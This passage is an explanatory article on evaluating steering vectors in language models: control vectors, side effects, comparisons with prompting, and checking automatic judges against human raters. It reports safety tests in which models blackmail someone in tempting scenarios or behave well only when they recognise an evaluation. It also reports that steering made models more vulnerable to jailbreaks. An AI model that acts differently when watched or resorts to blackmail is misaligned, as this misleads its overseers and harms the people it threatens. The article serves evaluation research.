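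A run with a coefficient of zero is also useful, because software can change a model's answers even without steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used such a run to measure differences between its own copy of the model and the system that had produced the original responses. It always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

### Controls in safety tests

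AI developers use steering in safety tests, where a misleading control can affect decisions about releasing a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated, to find out whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. The experiments use scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, as well as longer simulated audits.

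The Model Transparency Team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, describes the results. One control vector, made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness of being evaluated. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none and often made the model write that it was in an evaluation.

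These results are a good reason to include unrelated vectors in a test, although the article argues that they undermine the use of such vectors as a baseline. Without the bookshelf vector, a change in the blackmail rate would have looked like evidence about evaluation awareness. Random vectors might not have revealed the problem, since a difference between two real sentences may affect a model more than a random direction of the same length. A careful test needs both random vectors and unrelated vectors made from real sentences, with several of the latter instead of one.

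### Measure side effects

In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering one behaviour changes others. They steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests, show less bias or hallucinate less, then measured the other two targets and ten further behaviours, including sycophancy, claiming human traits, moral judgement and scientific reasoning.

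Steering changed truthfulness and reasoning, the usual checks in this research, relatively little. It had more effect on sycophancy and claims of human traits, and steering for one of the three targets could affect the other two. A user who checks only general knowledge could therefore miss the main side effects.

The most effective of the five steering methods, which removes a direction from the activations instead of adding a vector, also had the most side effects. The three methods that added a vector used directions of length one and coefficients from −3 to 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues got their best results in Qwen models of similar size with much longer vectors, so Siu and colleagues may have missed side effects that these three methods cause when steering is stronger. They also limited written answers to 64 tokens, which could hide problems that appear later in a reply.

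Steering only on relevant prompts reduced side effects, often with little loss of the intended effect. The software compared each prompt's activation with a reference direction and steered only if the two were similar enough.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of side effect. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. General tests covered fluency, knowledge and mathematics. Control tests checked whether the models still refused harmful requests, the behaviour closest to the one being changed. Robustness tests repeated those harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

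These are the results for difference-of-means vectors. Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests among the desired examples when making them, to keep the models safe:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
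| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

After steering, Llama 3.1 8B would pass a test on ordinary harmful requests, where its safety dropped by only 4 points, but its safety against jailbreaks fell by half. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests can also encourage it to answer disguised harmful ones. The other four methods they tested also made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

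Tests of general ability still matter. One trained vector lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% while slightly improving its safety on ordinary harmful requests.

Passing these tests means little if the vector does nothing. In bamdad's comparison, the unstable formality vector lowered Mistral's MMLU accuracy only from 58% to 53%, at a relative strength that reduced Qwen's to zero. Someone who hadn't checked the vector would have thought Mistral was robust.

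Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured trait expression, coherence and accuracy on the same answers. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a written description of a behaviour into a steering intervention. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions that separate examples with the behaviour from examples without it, then sets their strengths automatically. The researchers applied 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise, while Llama models explained their answers to 171 MMLU questions:

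| Model and measure | Neither | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, trait (up to 5) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence (up to 5) | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, trait | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Steering the smaller model to be educational reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing among four options. Some of the drop came from replies that the researchers marked wrong for not giving an answer in the required format. A user would find those replies unhelpful, but they don't show that the model had lost the knowledge.

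Across individual replies, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.3 in both models. Neither measure can stand in for the other.

The results show the risk of accepting an automatically chosen strength, but Sprejer and colleagues didn't search for a gentler setting, so we can't conclude that every steering vector has the same side effects.

### Compare with a plain prompt

A vector can pass every test so far and still be unnecessary, because prompting the model for the trait might work as well. Prompting is also easier, and it works with models whose activations the user can't access.

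Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gave the best overall balance. Their prompt kept accuracy and coherence intact, but it barely changed the behaviour, raising the average trait score by only 0.02 in the 70B model. Some behaviours, such as being professional, were already near the maximum on these questions, which left little room for improvement. The comparison doesn't show that prompting matched Auto Steer's effect on behaviour.

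To compare steering with prompting fairly, the user needs to tune the prompt as much as the vector. If they try 20 combinations of layer and strength, it makes sense to also try several prompt wordings and some example answers. The user can then compare the most coherent version of each method at the same trait score. A score of 80 from steering isn't an improvement on 75 from a prompt if a fifth of the steered replies are unreadable.

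The comparison should also include the prompt combined with the vector at a lower strength. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, that combination worked better than either method alone. Sprejer and colleagues had mixed results, perhaps because they kept Auto Steer at its usual strength. The 8B model expressed the traits most strongly with the combination, but its coherence was still poor. The 70B model expressed them less strongly with the combination than with Auto Steer alone.

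### Check the judge against people

Every score so far depends on a classifier or judge model that may evaluate steered text incorrectly. In Jumle's memory study, changing the judge reversed one of the conclusions.

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise at eight strengths, including zero. They then collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 native English speakers of how strongly the text expressed the emotion and how easy it was to understand.

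At a moderate coefficient of about 0.15, people generally noticed the intended emotion and could still understand the text. The coefficient strongly affected ratings for disgust (partial eta squared = 0.62) and fear (0.54) but hardly affected them for surprise (0.04). Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in ratings is associated with the coefficient after accounting for other factors.

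An automatic judge that agrees well with people on average across emotions may not work for a particular trait. Diallo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of text quality, and they conclude that automatic scoring can stand in for people. But the correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985, and at 0.157 the automatic score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in human ratings. The same model wrote the text and rated its quality, and a different judge might agree with people more or less closely.

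The emotion classifier had a reported accuracy of 66% on a balanced test with six emotions. That may be enough to detect a trend over many replies, but not to decide whether a single reply shows the emotion.

A small human check of the judge can reuse replies from the earlier tests. The sample should include unsteered replies, replies steered with random vectors and some broken text full of words linked to the trait. Raters shouldn't know which is which. If the judge gives the broken text high marks, the user has to correct the judge and repeat the sweep, because they may have chosen the wrong strength based on the original scores.

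### An example protocol for formality

Suppose a company wants a 7-billion-parameter model to write more formal replies to customer emails. The company has 200 pairs of formal and informal texts for making the vector, 50 emails for tuning and another 200 for testing. A judge scores formality and coherence from 0 to 100. The thresholds below are illustrative, as no study has established them, and a medical service would need stricter ones than a shop.

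| Test | Illustrative pass | If the vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text pairs into halves ten times and extract a vector from each half | Average cosine of at least 0.8 between halves, and none below 0.6 | Improve or add examples before steering anything |
| Sweep relative strengths from 0.02 to 0.3 at several layers, using the tuning emails | Formality rises by at least 15 points, average coherence is at least 75, and at least 95% of replies score 50 or more for coherence | Try other layers or another way of making the vector |
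| Compare with 19 random vectors and five unrelated contrast vectors on the test emails | The vector raises formality more than any control, at least half of the replies become more formal, and no more than 10% become less formal | Don't treat the effect as specific to formality |
| Measure side effects | MMLU accuracy and safe replies, with and without jailbreaks, each fall by no more than 2 points; at least 99% of names, dates and amounts stay correct | Reduce the strength or steer only on relevant prompts, then test again |
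| Compare with the best of ten prompts | Steering, alone or with the prompt, gives more formal replies at similar coherence and with no worse side effects | Use the prompt |
| Have two people rate 100 replies without knowing how the model produced them | Their average ratings correlate with the judge's at 0.7 or more for both formality and coherence | Correct the judge and repeat the tests that used it |

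Checking the side-effect limit requires a large test. At an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points with 200 questions and 1.1 points with 2,000. A drop of 2 points on the smaller test could easily be due to chance. Asking the same questions with and without steering makes the comparison more precise.

In a hypothetical test, the halves agree at 0.86 and the sweep selects a relative strength of 0.1. With the vector, average formality on the test emails rises from 52 to 74, and coherence is 86. With the best control, formality reaches only 56. The vector makes 150 replies more formal and 12 less formal, while 38 stay the same. Side effects are within the limits, and the human raters agree with the judge.

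However, the best prompt scores 78 for formality and 94 for coherence, so the vector alone fails the fifth test. Using that prompt with the vector at half strength raises formality to 85 and lowers coherence to 92. This gives the company a reason to use the vector, but it first has to repeat the control and side-effect tests with the prompt in place, because a prompt and a vector together can have a much larger effect than either alone.
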